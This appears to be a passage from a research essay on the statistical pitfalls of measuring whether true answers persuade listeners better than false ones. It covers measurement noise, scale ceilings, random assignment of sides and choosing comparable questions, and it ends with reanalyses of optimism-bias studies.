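In a persuasion study, the listener's actual starting belief is like the temperature, and her slider rating is like the heat rating. Adjusting for the rating removes only part of the head start. In the example where nobody was persuaded, it removed 28 of the 40 points and left 12.

Larger samples make false findings more likely, because they make any remaining confounding easier to detect. With a reliability of 0.8, which researchers usually consider good, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 9 per cent for 300 people and correlations of 0.4, compared with the intended 5 per cent. For 30,000 people and correlations of only 0.2, the rate is 25 per cent at the same reliability and 76 per cent at a reliability of 0.4. Error rates typically peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Single-question measures, such as a credence slider, often fall in this range.

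Averaging several ratings taken before the conversation reduces the spurious advantage. If one rating has a reliability of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the average of two has a reliability of 0.82 and the average of four has a reliability of 0.90. The spurious advantage is 12 points with one rating, 7 with two and 4 with four.

A latent-variable model treats the ratings as imperfect measures of an unobserved belief and adjusts for that belief. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, a family of such methods, which can keep false positives at the intended rate if their assumptions hold. With only one rating per listener, researchers can't estimate the ratings' reliability from the data, but they can try different values. In the example, assuming a reliability of 0.9 leaves a truth advantage of 9 points, 0.8 leaves 5 and 0.7 leaves none. The example therefore supports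 a truth advantage only if the slider's reliability is above 0.7.

### Straight-line adjustments to a curved relation

Adjusting for starting belief can mislead even when that belief is measured perfectly, if the adjustment has the wrong form. *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre treatment variables* (2024) makes the general point that when groups differ at the start, the estimate is sensitive to the form of the adjustment. Analysis of covariance normally fits a straight line, but a Bayesian listener's final belief is a curved function of her starting belief.

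The table applies each analysis to the question whose two answers start at 70 and 30. The last column shows the results for Bayesian listeners who start close to those averages and hear equally strong arguments (an L of 2.72). A positive number is an apparent truth advantage, in points.

| Analysis | Nobody is persuaded | Both sides argue equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Final credence alone | 40 | 33 |
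| Change scores | 0 | −7 |
| Covariance, exact starting belief | 0 | −2 |
| Covariance, reliability of 0.7 | 12 | 8 |

With exact ratings, analysis of covariance comes closer to the right answer than change scores do. With noisy ratings, it produces a false truth advantage of 8 points. Subtracting the control group's 12 points from this gives −4. The subtraction removes the effect of the noise but not the effect of the curve.

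Curvature can also create false interactions. Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, imagines professors who rate applicants to a PhD programme only by the logarithm of their score on an entrance exam. Applicants with more research experience also tend to have higher exam scores. In a regression, the exam then appears to matter less for experienced applicants, although the professors ignore experience. This happens because each extra exam point raises the rating less at high scores, where most of the experienced applicants are. If experience and exam scores were negatively correlated, the false interaction would have the opposite sign.

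Truth and starting belief are similarly correlated, and sorting listeners into broad groups by starting belief doesn't fully remove the correlation. Among listeners who start below 50, those rating true claims might average 40 and those rating false claims 20. An equally strong argument would raise a Bayesian listener's belief by 24 points from a start of 40, but by only about 20 points from a start of 20. The group would therefore show a truth advantage of about 4 points caused only by the difference in starting belief.

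For his paper *Interacting with Curves*, Simonsohn simulated 300 scenarios that had curved effects but no interaction. He reports on the blog Data Colada that ordinary linear regression did very badly. The binning estimator, a popular method that fits separate regressions at low, medium and high values of one variable, produced false interactions more than 70 per cent of the time in several scenarios. Generalized additive models, which estimate the shape of each curve from the data, did well. In a persuasion study, this means estimating from the data how final belief depends on starting belief. The starting beliefs for true and false claims must also overlap, because if no listener started at 20 on a true claim, the data can't show how a listener who did would respond.

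The political scientists who proposed the binning estimator reply that it answers a different question from Simonsohn's. *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) describes a similar split among researchers over whether there is an interaction when groups respond identically to the same heat but experience different amounts of it. A persuasion study could ask whether arguments for true claims work better than arguments for equally believable false ones, or whether they work better given listeners' actual starting beliefs. Only the first comparison isolates the quality of the arguments.

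### Answers piled at 0 and 100

Statisticians call an answer censored if a ceiling effect has held it at 100, because we then know only that the underlying value is at least 100. Three kinds of regression deal with answers piled up at the end of the scale, each with its own assumptions about the listener.

A Tobit model assumes that underlying conviction continues past the ends of the scale and that errors are normally distributed with constant spread. It treats 100 as "100 or more" and uses the other answers to estimate how much more. This suits the listener who moves up a fixed number of points. It can mislead when people who answer 100 mean certainty or are rounding up from 96. It also doesn't correct for the way Bayesian shifts shrink before anyone reaches the end of the scale. In the 70 and 30 question, where nobody answers 100, a Tobit model gives the same result as ordinary regression.

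Ordered probit uses only the order of the answers. It divides the scale into bands, assumes that answers reflect an underlying conviction that is normally distributed, and estimates the thresholds at which people move from one band to the next. Moving from 90 to 100 can therefore represent a larger change in conviction than moving from 50 to 60. The usual version assumes that the thresholds and the spread of conviction are the same for true and false claims. If listeners are more divided about false claims, more of them may answer 100 even if their average conviction is no higher, and the estimate of persuasion toward false claims may be too high.

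Beta regression treats credence as a proportion whose spread can shrink near the ends of the scale. In its usual form, effects add up in log-odds, as they do for a Bayesian. But the beta distribution excludes answers of exactly 0 and 100, so researchers must either move those answers inward by an arbitrary amount, as they must when calculating log-odds shifts, or model them separately. Separate modelling can give conflicting results. For example, arguments for the truth might make more people certain than arguments for false answers do, but shift everyone else less.

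Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, tested what happens when analysts ignore the limits of a scale. They simulated two unrelated influences on an outcome, each with an effect of 1 and no interaction between them, then recorded every value below a floor as the floor. They generated 10,000 data sets for each condition, with 250 to 1,000 people in each. Linear regression produced far too many false interactions, even when the floor affected relatively few answers. The highest floor they tested for error rates affects about 28 per cent of answers, by calculation, and the expected false interaction is about 0.2, a fifth the size of each real effect. With 1,000 people, an interaction of that size would almost always be statistically significant. A ceiling produces false interactions in the same way.

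The Tobit model kept false positives at the expected 5 per cent, but it had an advantage because Domingue and colleagues had generated the simulated data from a Tobit model. Real listeners' ratings may not follow that model. For scales whose steps may be unequal, Domingue and colleagues suggest ordinal models such as ordered probit.

Studies that record only which answer a listener chooses have a similar problem. Domingue and colleagues tested two influences of equal strength and found that linear regression produced too many false interactions at every sample size they tried once more than 75 per cent of people gave the same answer. Logistic regression, which works in log-odds, kept false interactions at the expected rate when the data came from a logistic model. They cite a real case in which a genetic risk for depression appeared to interact with trauma under linear regression but not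 under logistic regression.

### A ceiling check in practice

Researchers can also test directly whether a ceiling explains their result. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight language models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from below 4. This lowered the grades given by seven models, and the average drop across all eight was about 0.25 points. Many grades started near 5 because the texts were fairly good, so a ceiling effect might explain the drop.

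The researchers regressed the change in grade on the distance between the original grade and 5 across the 160 combinations of model and text. Each extra point of distance was associated with a drop that was 0.211 points smaller (95% interval 0.013 to 0.408), as a ceiling explanation predicts. After they adjusted for model and type of text, the coefficient was 0.297, but the interval included zero (−0.054 to 0.647). When they looked only at the size of the change, ignoring its direction, the adjusted coefficient was −0.016 (−0.139 to 0.107), so changes were about equally large near the ceiling and far from it.

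Finally, they looked only at the 60 combinations whose original grade was at least 3 and below 4.5. Fifty of the 60 changes were still negative, and the average was −0.227 (−0.343 to −0.098), close to the overall figure. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that closeness to the ceiling is not a sufficient explanation. This last check is the best support for that conclusion, because the effect appeared where grades had room to move both ways. The regressions don't settle whether the ceiling contributed, because the adjusted coefficient for the signed change was higher but less certain.

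Reusing this regression in a persuasion study can mislead because the original rating enters both the distance to the ceiling and the change, so noise in that rating makes the two correlate. Kapetanovic and colleagues largely avoided this by averaging up to 400 grades per combination. With one rating per listener and a reliability of 0.7, the change among people who heard no persuader would rise by 0.3 points for each extra point of distance from 100. Those who start at 10 would gain 15 points and those who start at 90 would lose 9, which looks like a ceiling effect but is only regression to the mean. Running the same regression on the control group would show how much of the coefficient comes from noise.

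## Assigning sides at random and choosing comparable claims

Researchers can prevent some of these problems before they collect any data by randomly assigning who defends which answer and by choosing true and false answers that listeners find about equally believable. Choosing comparable answers is harder, because researchers can't randomly assign which answers are true, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia.

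### Persuaders who choose their own side

Outside experiments, people usually choose which answer to argue for. They may pick the one they believe, the one they can defend best or the one the listener already half accepts. Suppose half of all persuaders are good and move listeners 20 points whichever side they argue, while the other half are weak and move them 10. If 80 per cent of the good persuaders choose the true answer, perhaps because they know more, and the weak ones choose at random, true answers will gain about 16 points on average and false ones about 13. True answers will seem more persuasive only because good persuaders chose them more often.

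Thaler (2023) found in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* that the choice of side also depends on the listener. The experiment had 375 senders and 375 receivers, all American social media users, half Democrats or Democratic-leaning and half Republicans. Receivers first said how likely they thought each of two possible answers to a factual question was. One question gave the rate of violent felonies among citizens in Texas, 213 per 100,000, and asked whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower. Each sender learned the correct answer and then chose a one-sentence message that gave either that answer or the wrong one. Senders made this choice for each of 11 starting beliefs the receiver might hold, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Some senders earned more when the receiver rated their message as probably true, while the rating did not affect the others' pay.

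On political questions where they knew the receiver's party, paid senders chose the false message about 30 per cent of the time. The estimated rate was 25 percentage points higher for a receiver certain of the false answer than for one certain of the true answer. Unpaid senders chose the false message less often, 21 per cent of the time, and the corresponding difference was only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

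If persuaders behaved like the paid senders, false answers would reach listeners who already believed them more, on average, than true answers would. Suppose half the listeners start with a credence of 20 in the false answer and half with 80. Under random assignment, listeners' average starting credence in the answer they hear defended is 50 for both true and false answers. With the paid senders' choices, it is 57.5 for false answers and 53.2 for true ones. Even if nobody changed their mind, average final credence in the defended answer would be about 4 points higher for false answers.

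Persuaders' loyalties can also affect whether they tell the truth. In the raw data from Thaler's experiment, unpaid senders who knew the correct answer were 38 per cent more likely to send a false message when the truth was awkward for their own party. The senders only picked a sentence, so the experiment can't show how well they would have argued for it.

When a single adviser argues before a judge, debate researchers call the setup "assigned consultancy" if the researcher chooses which answer the adviser defends and "open consultancy" if the adviser chooses.

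### What drawing lots secures

Competitive debaters are used to defending whatever side they get. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 of them at four international tournaments, where organisers announce a motion, draw lots for who proposes and who opposes it, and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers asked debaters how likely various factual statements were to be true, each of which would help one side if true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

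Before the random draw for sides, average credence in the facts that favoured the motion was 50.2 among debaters who would later propose it and 50.1 among those who would oppose it, according to the study's online appendix (2022). The two groups also had similar experience, past success and political views. Random assignment tends to balance groups in everything, including qualities that nobody measured, such as charm. If true answers then do better, the explanation can't be that more skilful people chose to defend them.

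Assigning sides by lottery also affects what people can infer from a persuader's side. In their first write-up, Schwardmann and colleagues (2019) point out that debaters know about the lottery, so they have no reason to treat their own side as a clue to which side is right. The same applies to listeners who know about it. Thaler's paid senders told the truth about 70 per cent of the time, so a receiver who knew this and started with 50 per cent confidence in an answer could reasonably move to 70 per cent just from seeing that the sender had picked it. If she knows that a researcher assigned the side by lottery, she should stay at 50 per cent until she hears an argument.

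Researchers must therefore decide what to tell listeners about how persuaders got their sides. If listeners assume that persuaders chose freely, they may move toward either answer simply because someone seems to believe it. When starting beliefs differ, equal influence of this kind will produce unequal shifts on the scale. The hint that Jones and colleagues gave some listeners, an answer without reasons, helps researchers measure how far people move before they hear any argument.

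However, the balance between debaters' beliefs did not last. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side had come to believe the facts that suited it. The gap between them was 7 points, and it was still about 5 points after an hour of debate. Schwardmann and colleagues call this self-persuasion. At the two online tournaments, they offered some debaters ten times as much money for accurate answers and found no evidence that this shrank the gap in factual beliefs. Debaters had mostly thought of arguments for their own side, but the researchers estimate in the appendix that this explains only about a seventh of the gap.

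Self-persuasion may matter to an audience, since debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side received higher scores. Assigning sides at random makes the two groups similar, but it does not make them equally likely to believe the side they defend. If 70 per cent of persuaders believe the true answer to begin with, about 70 per cent of those assigned the true side will be sincere, compared with about 30 per cent of those assigned the false side.

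Whether this counts as a distortion depends on the question. People tend to find it easier to argue for what they believe, so a researcher studying how well true answers fare among people may want to include this effect. To test whether true answers have better arguments, a researcher should ask persuaders for their own answers before assigning sides at random, then compare sincere defenders of true answers with sincere defenders of false ones. The issue arises whenever people do the persuading, as they did in one part of the work by Jones and colleagues.

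### What the lottery leaves unequal

Randomly assigning sides determines which answer a persuader defends, but not which answer is true. The comparison can show that, on these questions, listeners moved further when persuaders defended the true answers. But the true answers may also differ from the false ones in other ways, such as prior plausibility (the main focus so far), the available evidence and the wording.

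Most researchers hope to detect the effect of better evidence, but the evidence a persuader can find in five minutes is only loosely related to the evidence that exists. A popular myth may have books, films and thousands of web pages supporting it, while the correction appears in one technical report. A language model trained on all of this can produce many arguments for the myth. On other questions, the researchers may have invented the false answer themselves, leaving its defender with nothing to cite. The truth advantage could therefore be small on popular myths and large on invented falsehoods, even though the true answers are equally true.

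Wording can reveal which answer is true. Quiz writers have to make the true answer strictly correct, so they may add qualifiers such as "usually" or "in most countries" that the false answer doesn't need. Listeners who have taken many tests may have learned to favour the cautious option. Short answers of the same form, such as "day 9" and "day 5", avoid this.

All of these differences vary from question to question, so the number of questions limits what a study can show, however many people take part. The people who write debating motions try to make them balanced, but Schwardmann and colleagues report that at the first two tournaments, proposition teams won most of the parallel debates only 43 per cent of the time. Nearly 200 debaters took part, but there were only nine motions, and nine tosses of a fair coin would often give a result that uneven. The result is therefore weak evidence that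 the motions were harder to propose than to oppose.

The same arithmetic applies to a truth advantage. Suppose it varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a study uses 25 questions. Even if the researchers measured the advantage on each question perfectly, the average would have a standard error of 20/√25, or 4 points, and a 95 per cent interval of about 8 points in each direction. Adding listeners would not narrow that interval. An analysis that treats every conversation as independent will give a much smaller standard error, which will be wrong unless the researchers only want to draw conclusions about those 25 questions.

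### Persuaders who will not defend the falsehood

Persuaders randomly assigned to defend a false answer may not comply. They may refuse, start well and then concede, or argue so feebly that the listener notices. Noncompliance is rarely a problem for true answers, so it tends to create an imbalance between the sides. Language models trained to be honest are an obvious example. GPT-5.6 Sol often corrected the false claims it was meant to support.

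The analyst's next step can change the result considerably, as an invented example shows. Half of the questions in a study have a subtle false answer, such as a date that is wrong by a few years, and half have an absurd one. Persuaders assigned to the true answer always defend it, and move listeners 15 points toward it. Those assigned to a subtle false answer also defend it, and move listeners 20 points toward it. Those assigned to an absurd answer concede, which moves listeners 10 points toward the truth and so counts as −10 for the assigned side. If they had argued for the absurd answer, they would have moved listeners 6 points toward it.

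| Treatment of the concessions | Average shift toward false answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Count every conversation under its assigned side | 5 | 10 |
| Drop the conversations with concessions | 20 | −5 |
| Use the result that full compliance would have produced | 13 | 2 |

The analysis in the bottom row is impossible because the persuaders never made those arguments. Medical statisticians face the same choice when patients stop taking a drug. They call the analysis in the top row intention-to-treat and the one in the middle row per-protocol.

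Analysis by assignment keeps the benefit of randomization because it compares the groups exactly as they were assigned. It is also useful in practice because it shows what happens when someone tells this system to promote a falsehood. But it counts the persuader's reluctance to lie as part of the truth's advantage. If the developer released a more obedient model, most of the 10-point advantage would vanish, although the facts and the arguments for them would be the same.

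Dropping the concessions loses the protection of random assignment. In the example, it means comparing true answers on all questions with false answers on only the subtle ones, where false answers are most persuasive. Researchers can partly fix this by comparing both sides on the same questions. If persuaders argue as assigned on the subtle questions but never on the absurd ones, a comparison on the subtle questions alone is fair, but it leaves out half the study.

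Even this repair fails if concessions depend on the listener. If a persuader gives up only when the listener raises a good objection, removing those conversations removes the listeners who were hardest to fool and makes false claims look more persuasive than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's high success rate when it did argue for false claims may come partly from skill and partly from which claims it was willing to defend.

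Sorting cases into compliant and non-compliant is uncertain because someone has to read the transcripts and judge whether a weak defence is an honest attempt or a disguised concession. If readers exclude weak defences of false answers as concessions but keep weak defences of true answers, they will raise the average quality of the remaining arguments for false answers.

Reporting both analyses is better than choosing one, and researchers can add upper and lower limits based on what the missing arguments might have achieved. In the example, suppose a real defence of the absurd falsehoods could plausibly have moved listeners by anything from 0 to 20 points. The average for falsehood under full compliance would then lie between 10 and 20 points, and the truth advantage between 5 and −5. A study with so many concessions can't support a narrower range. Harmless questions help to prevent the problem,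 because a model or a person who won't argue against vaccines may be willing to argue for day 5.

### Making starting beliefs equal

Researchers have several ways to choose questions or listeners so that true and false answers start level. They differ in what else they change.

**Norming.** The simplest method is to ask a separate group about each question beforehand and keep the questions whose two answers they find equally believable. Each question needs many raters. Suppose belief in the true answer starts at 65 out of 100 on average across all candidate questions, with a standard deviation of 10 between questions, and the researchers ask 20 people about each one. If individual ratings for a question have a standard deviation of 30, some questions will score 50 only because those 20 people happened to be unusually doubtful. On average, the true answers that score 50 will really start at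 about 55 and their rivals at about 45, so the "matched" answers are about 9 points apart. With 200 people per question, the gap falls to just over 1 point.

**Admitting only undecided listeners.** Researchers can measure each person's starting belief and admit only those who are undecided, which limits differences between individuals as well as between averages. Costello and colleagues did this when they accepted only people who rated their conspiracy theory between 25 and 75. A range that wide still allows average starting beliefs to differ. If credence among those admitted averages 60 in the true answer and 40 in the false answer, equally strong arguments with an L of 2.72 will move a Bayesian listener at those averages 20 points toward the truth and 24 toward the falsehood. A narrower range reduces this difference but excludes more people. Those who remain may also be unusual, because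 someone who is undecided about a widely known fact may know very little about the subject and may be easier to persuade in either direction.

Asking listeners for the median of their own beliefs starts everyone at 50 without excluding anyone. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people for a number that they thought was equally likely to be above or below the correct answer to a factual question. A message then told them that the answer was above their number, or that it was below, and they rated how likely the message was to come from a truthful source. Because people had said both possibilities were equally likely, a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from either message and would rate it the same.

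A persuasion study could use the same method. Suppose a listener gives 190 as her median for the number of bones in an adult's body. The persuader then argues either that the number is above 190, which is true, or that it is below 190, which is false. For a listener whose median is 230, the question would be whether the number is above or below 230, and "below" would be true. Because each question is set at the listener's own median, she starts out thinking the true and false answers are equally likely. Across listeners, "above" and "below" can also each be true about half the time, so that the wording doesn't favour the truth.

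This depends on people reporting their median estimate. Someone who thinks a town probably has about 10,000 people, but sees a 30 per cent chance that it has 100,000, might report the average, 37,000. She is 70 per cent confident that the population is below that number, so she doesn't start undecided. Asking how confident she is of this after she gives her number would reveal the mistake.

Careless guesses can give the true side an advantage. Suppose a listener blurts out 150 for the number of bones but would say 190 after a moment's thought. Her second thoughts favour "above 150", which is true. Second thoughts can mislead, but correcting a careless slip usually brings a guess closer to the truth. The true side may therefore gain a few points before the persuader has done anything. A control group that reconsiders its guesses without a persuader would show the size of this gain.

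On political questions, the bias is instead against the true message, which always means that listeners were wrong in a particular direction. If someone's guess about crime is too high because high crime suits her party, the true message is that crime is lower than she guessed, which she doesn't want to hear. In an earlier version of the study, *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people trusted true messages 6 percentage points less than false ones on political topics, with no such gap on neutral topics. A persuasion study that used this method for politics would start both sides at 50, but the true side would still be harder to argue.

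Senders seem to expect this. In a second experiment, Thaler showed senders a receiver's median and asked them to choose between the "greater than" and "less than" messages. Paid senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the true one did. They were right that party matters, but they overestimated how much. A listener's credence of 50 in an answer doesn't show whether she would like that answer to be true.

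**Pairing each true answer with the most common wrong one.** Researchers can also ask a group the question without offering any answers, and use the most common wrong reply as the false answer. Concept inventories get their wrong options this way, and day 5 is that kind of answer. This method ensures that the true answer doesn't win merely because the false one was implausible, and it keeps both answers on the same subject and in the same form. However, the most common wrong answer may be more popular than the right one, which would give the false answer a head start.

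For some questions, researchers can choose the true answer at random. They could toss a coin to choose between a jar with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones and a jar with the numbers reversed. A persuader watches 20 draws from the chosen jar, with the ball put back each time, and has to convince a listener that the jar is mostly red or mostly blue. "Mostly red" is true half the time, so its plausibility and wording are the same for true and false answers. If true answers still persuade better, it must be because the chosen jar produces more evidence for them.

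How much that helps depends on how much evidence the persuader must show. Suppose the persuader may show the listener any 5 of the 20 draws, and the listener takes them at face value. A persuader for the false colour will have 5 suitable balls 95 per cent of the time, and a persuader for the true colour almost always will, so the truth has hardly any advantage. If the rules require 10 balls, the persuader for the true colour will have enough 87 per cent of the time and the persuader for the false colour only 24 per cent, so the contest favours the truth.

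No other method isolates the effect of truth so cleanly. A researcher could do something similar with two versions of a crime story that have different culprits, giving the persuader one to read. But these listeners know only what the persuader tells them about the jar or the story. Outside the laboratory, people can compare an argument with everything else they know, which may be their main protection against falsehood.

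### Whether plausibility should be removed

That last difficulty affects every form of matching, and it leads to a disagreement about what a fair comparison is. The argument for removing differences in plausibility is that listeners who finish closer to the truth only because they started there haven't been persuaded by the conversation. Someone who relies on such conversations will be disappointed on questions whose true answers sound wrong, which are the questions where people most need help.

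The opposite case starts from the fact that true answers tend to sound more believable because people know things. This knowledge shapes their starting beliefs, and they also use it to judge the persuader. Suppose a listener thinks a persuader is equally likely to be reliable (right 90 per cent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If he makes a claim she considers 90 per cent likely, the chance that he is reliable rises to 62 per cent, and his next claim, on something she is undecided about, has an L of 3.0. If she had considered his first claim only 10 per cent likely, the chance that he is reliable would have fallen to 26 per cent, and the same next claim would have had an L of only 1.5.

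This listener is a perfect Bayesian, but the same words are twice as strong evidence for her when they follow a plausible claim. Truthful persuaders will make plausible claims more often, so she will tend, with good reason, to find them more convincing. Converting her beliefs to log-odds doesn't remove this effect. Choosing questions on which true and false claims sound equally plausible removes it, but also removes one of the ways conversation can favour the truth.

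Matching also leaves an unusual set of questions. Suppose the true answer's plausibility is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. If researchers keep only the questions where it lies between 45 and 55, they discard 89 per cent of them. Those left involve surprising truths and attractive myths, where common knowledge is missing or misleading. A study of such questions might find a smaller truth advantage than ordinary questions would show, because listeners know less that would help them judge the answers.

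It might also find a larger one. Researchers need to be sure of their answer key, so they will often choose surprising truths that have a short, decisive proof. Most people can see that day 9 is right once someone points out that the starter doubles overnight. Few disputes about history or medicine can be settled so quickly. The selection could therefore bias the result in either direction, and researchers can't tell which from the matched questions.

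Treating plausibility as knowledge is also flawed, because plausibility reflects more than what people know. In Thaler's question about violent crime, Republicans gave an average credence of 56 to the answer that undocumented immigrants had the higher rate, and Democrats gave it 35. Both groups had the same facts available and only one answer was correct, so politics must have accounted for a good part of the answer's plausibility. On topics like this, an analyst who leaves plausibility in the comparison attributes to an answer's truth a persuasive advantage or disadvantage that comes from the listeners' party.

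A study with a wide range of questions can estimate the truth advantage separately for answers that start at 30, 50 and 70, instead of matching true and false answers in advance. If the advantage appears at every level, plausibility can't explain it. Readers can also see whether it appears only where the truth started well ahead. This approach takes many more questions than a matched design, and the study needs both true and false answers at each level.

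### Total pull and added pull

Much of the disagreement goes away once the two sides say which quantity they want to measure. The total pull toward truth is how strongly people's beliefs favour the truth after the procedure, including the effect of what they knew beforehand. For a question with two answers, it is the average final credence in the true answer minus 50. The pull added by the procedure is the same average minus what the average credence in the true answer would have been without the procedure, which a no-persuasion control measures.

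Total pull and added pull can be related to the scores in earlier examples. When half the listeners hear each side, the truth advantage in final credence is exactly twice the total pull. If a control group would not have drifted, the truth advantage in raw shift is exactly twice the added pull. People who report final credence are therefore measuring something different from people who report raw shift, and both may be right.

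Suppose the arguments for the true answer really are better, with an L of 4 compared with 2.72 for the false answer. The table shows how Bayesian listeners would respond on a matched question, where credence in the true answer starts at 50, and on an ordinary question, where it starts at 70.

| | Matched question | Ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in the truth at the start | 50 | 70 |
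| After hearing the case for the truth | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| After hearing the case for the falsehood | 26.9 | 46.2 |
| Average of the two | 53.4 | 68.3 |
| Total pull | 3.4 | 18.3 |
| Added pull | 3.4 | −1.7 |

The procedure makes people's beliefs slightly more accurate on the matched question. On the ordinary question, the same arguments leave people slightly less accurate than if they had heard none, because they start closer to the true answer and so have more room to move toward the false one. They still end up clearly favoring the true answer.

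A developer who plans to train on people's verdicts needs the total pull, since it determines how often the verdicts will be right. Anyone deciding whether to hold a debate needs the added pull on the kind of question they face. Neither directly measures whether the truth has better arguments. A matched question is more useful for that, because the sign of its pull shows which side's arguments were stronger.

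All of these figures assume that half the persuaders defend the falsehood, because the lottery assigns the sides. People who choose their own side may mostly choose the truth, as Thaler's senders did. If 70 per cent of persuaders on the ordinary question defended the true answer, whatever their listeners believed, average credence in it would rise from 70 to 77. Conversation would improve beliefs on that question as long as more than about 54 per cent of persuaders argued for the truth.

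## Reanalyses of earlier claims that beliefs change asymmetrically

Psychologists have argued about this problem in other settings. Some reported that beliefs move further after good news than after bad news. Others found that repeating a statement raises belief in it mainly when people are unsure whether it is true. The limits of the scale could explain at least part of both differences.

### Learning from good and bad news

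*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) uses the following figures to illustrate its experiment. If a woman puts her risk of getting cancer at 40 per cent, learns that the average for people like her is 30 per cent, and later puts her own risk at 31 per cent, the good news has moved her estimate 9 points. If a man starts at 10 per cent, sees the same average and later says 14 per cent, the bad news has moved his estimate only 4 points.

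In the experiment, 19 people estimated their risk of 80 bad events, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average risk for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again. Fifteen of the 19 changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The slope relating the size of the change to the size of the original error was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news.

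Sharot and colleagues concluded that people learn selectively, which would explain why they stay optimistic despite contrary evidence. They checked several other explanations. People remembered good and bad news equally well, and the difference in learning remained after adjusting for how common each event was. On half the trials, people estimated the chance that the event would not happen, so a high number was not always bad. First estimates were also about equally wrong before good and bad news, but the sample was too small for this check to be strong. The result (t = 1.85) gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the errors may have differed.

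### How an unbiased person can show the same pattern

Shah, Harris, Bird, Catmur and Hahn challenged this conclusion in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016). The same five researchers had already argued in *Autism, optimism and positive events* (Harris et al., 2013) that the evidence for optimism about personal risk was unsound.

Participants in this task estimate their own risk but receive news about the average person's risk. A non-smoker can reasonably put her risk of lung cancer below the average. If she is a Bayesian, her odds equal the average person's odds multiplied by a ratio that reflects what she knows about herself. When she learns the true average, she multiplies the corresponding odds by the same ratio.

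Everyone in the table learns that the average risk is 30 per cent. Those who get good news had estimated 40 per cent, and those who get bad news had estimated 20 per cent, so each estimate was wrong by 10 points.

| Ratio of own odds to average odds | Own risk after good news | Own risk after bad news | Shifts (good, bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 31.8 to 23.1 | 14.9 to 23.1 | 8.7, 8.2 |
| 1.00 | 40.0 to 30.0 | 20.0 to 30.0 | 10.0, 10.0 |
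| 1.55 | 50.8 to 39.9 | 27.9 to 39.9 | 10.9, 12.0 |

People who think they are safer than average change their estimates more after good news than after bad news, even though they treat both alike. Their low estimates are squeezed together near the bottom of the scale, where the same error about the average risk produces a smaller change. People who think they are at higher risk than average show the opposite pattern.

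These differences are small, but sorting the news incorrectly can make them larger. Garrett and Sharot (2017), who defend the original finding in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, give the example of someone who puts her own risk of robbery at 10 per cent and the average risk at 40. She learns that the average is 30. This is good news, and a Bayesian in her position would lower her own estimate to about 7. But because 30 is higher than 10, the original method classes it as bad news and records her revision as a 3-point move in the wrong direction. Cases like this lower the average shift recorded for bad news.

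According to Garrett and Sharot, Shah and colleagues simulated 52 Bayesians who learned about an event with an average risk of 30 per cent. About 93 per cent of them had ratios below 1, and the mean ratio was 0.70. The simulated Bayesians changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, so this pattern alone could not prove that real people were biased.

Events that people hope for offer a better test. Learning that an event is rarer than expected is good news about cancer but bad news about winning a prize. If optimism causes the asymmetry, people should revise their estimates further downward than upward for cancer, and further upward than downward for the prize. If the scale causes it, they should revise further downward for both, provided both events are rare. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* describes this apparent pessimism about rare positive events as the critics'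 crucial prediction, and Shah and colleagues reported finding it.

### Three tests of the original finding

Garrett and Sharot answered with three tests, one of which dealt with the sorting problem. In two earlier studies, people had estimated the average person's risk as well as their own, so researchers could class news as good or bad by comparing it with their estimate of the average risk. People still changed their estimates more after good news. In one of these studies, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), prior beliefs could explain a similar asymmetry in estimates of the average person's risk, but the asymmetry in estimates of their own risk remained.

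Another test compared 32 people with Bayesians who had the same starting beliefs. People departed further from the Bayesian answer after bad news. Their mean ratio was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, whereas the critics' simulation had assumed 0.70. But the mean is a poor summary, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite in log-odds but average 1.25. Many of the ratios could therefore be below 1 even though their mean is slightly above it.

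*Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, 2017) offers stronger evidence. Its 27 participants changed their beliefs by 1.1 points more after good news than after bad. Bayesians with the same beliefs would have changed theirs by 0.9 points more after bad news. The scale can't explain the participants' asymmetry if an unbiased person would have shown the reverse.

The third test concerned positive events. Garrett and Sharot simulated people whose first estimates were random and whose second estimates fell at a random point between the first estimate and the true figure. When the simulation used the critics' lists of mostly uncommon events, all 1,000 simulated experiments showed a significant asymmetry. The simulated people seemed optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones, as Shah and colleagues had reported for real people.

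The asymmetry arises because low true figures leave more room for overestimates than for underestimates. If the true figure is 30 and first estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those above it are 35 points too high on average, while those below it are 15 points too low. People who correct half of every error will therefore lower overestimates by an average of 17.5 points and raise underestimates by 7.5. When the events' true figures were centred on 50, only 5 per cent of the simulated experiments showed a significant asymmetry, as expected by chance.

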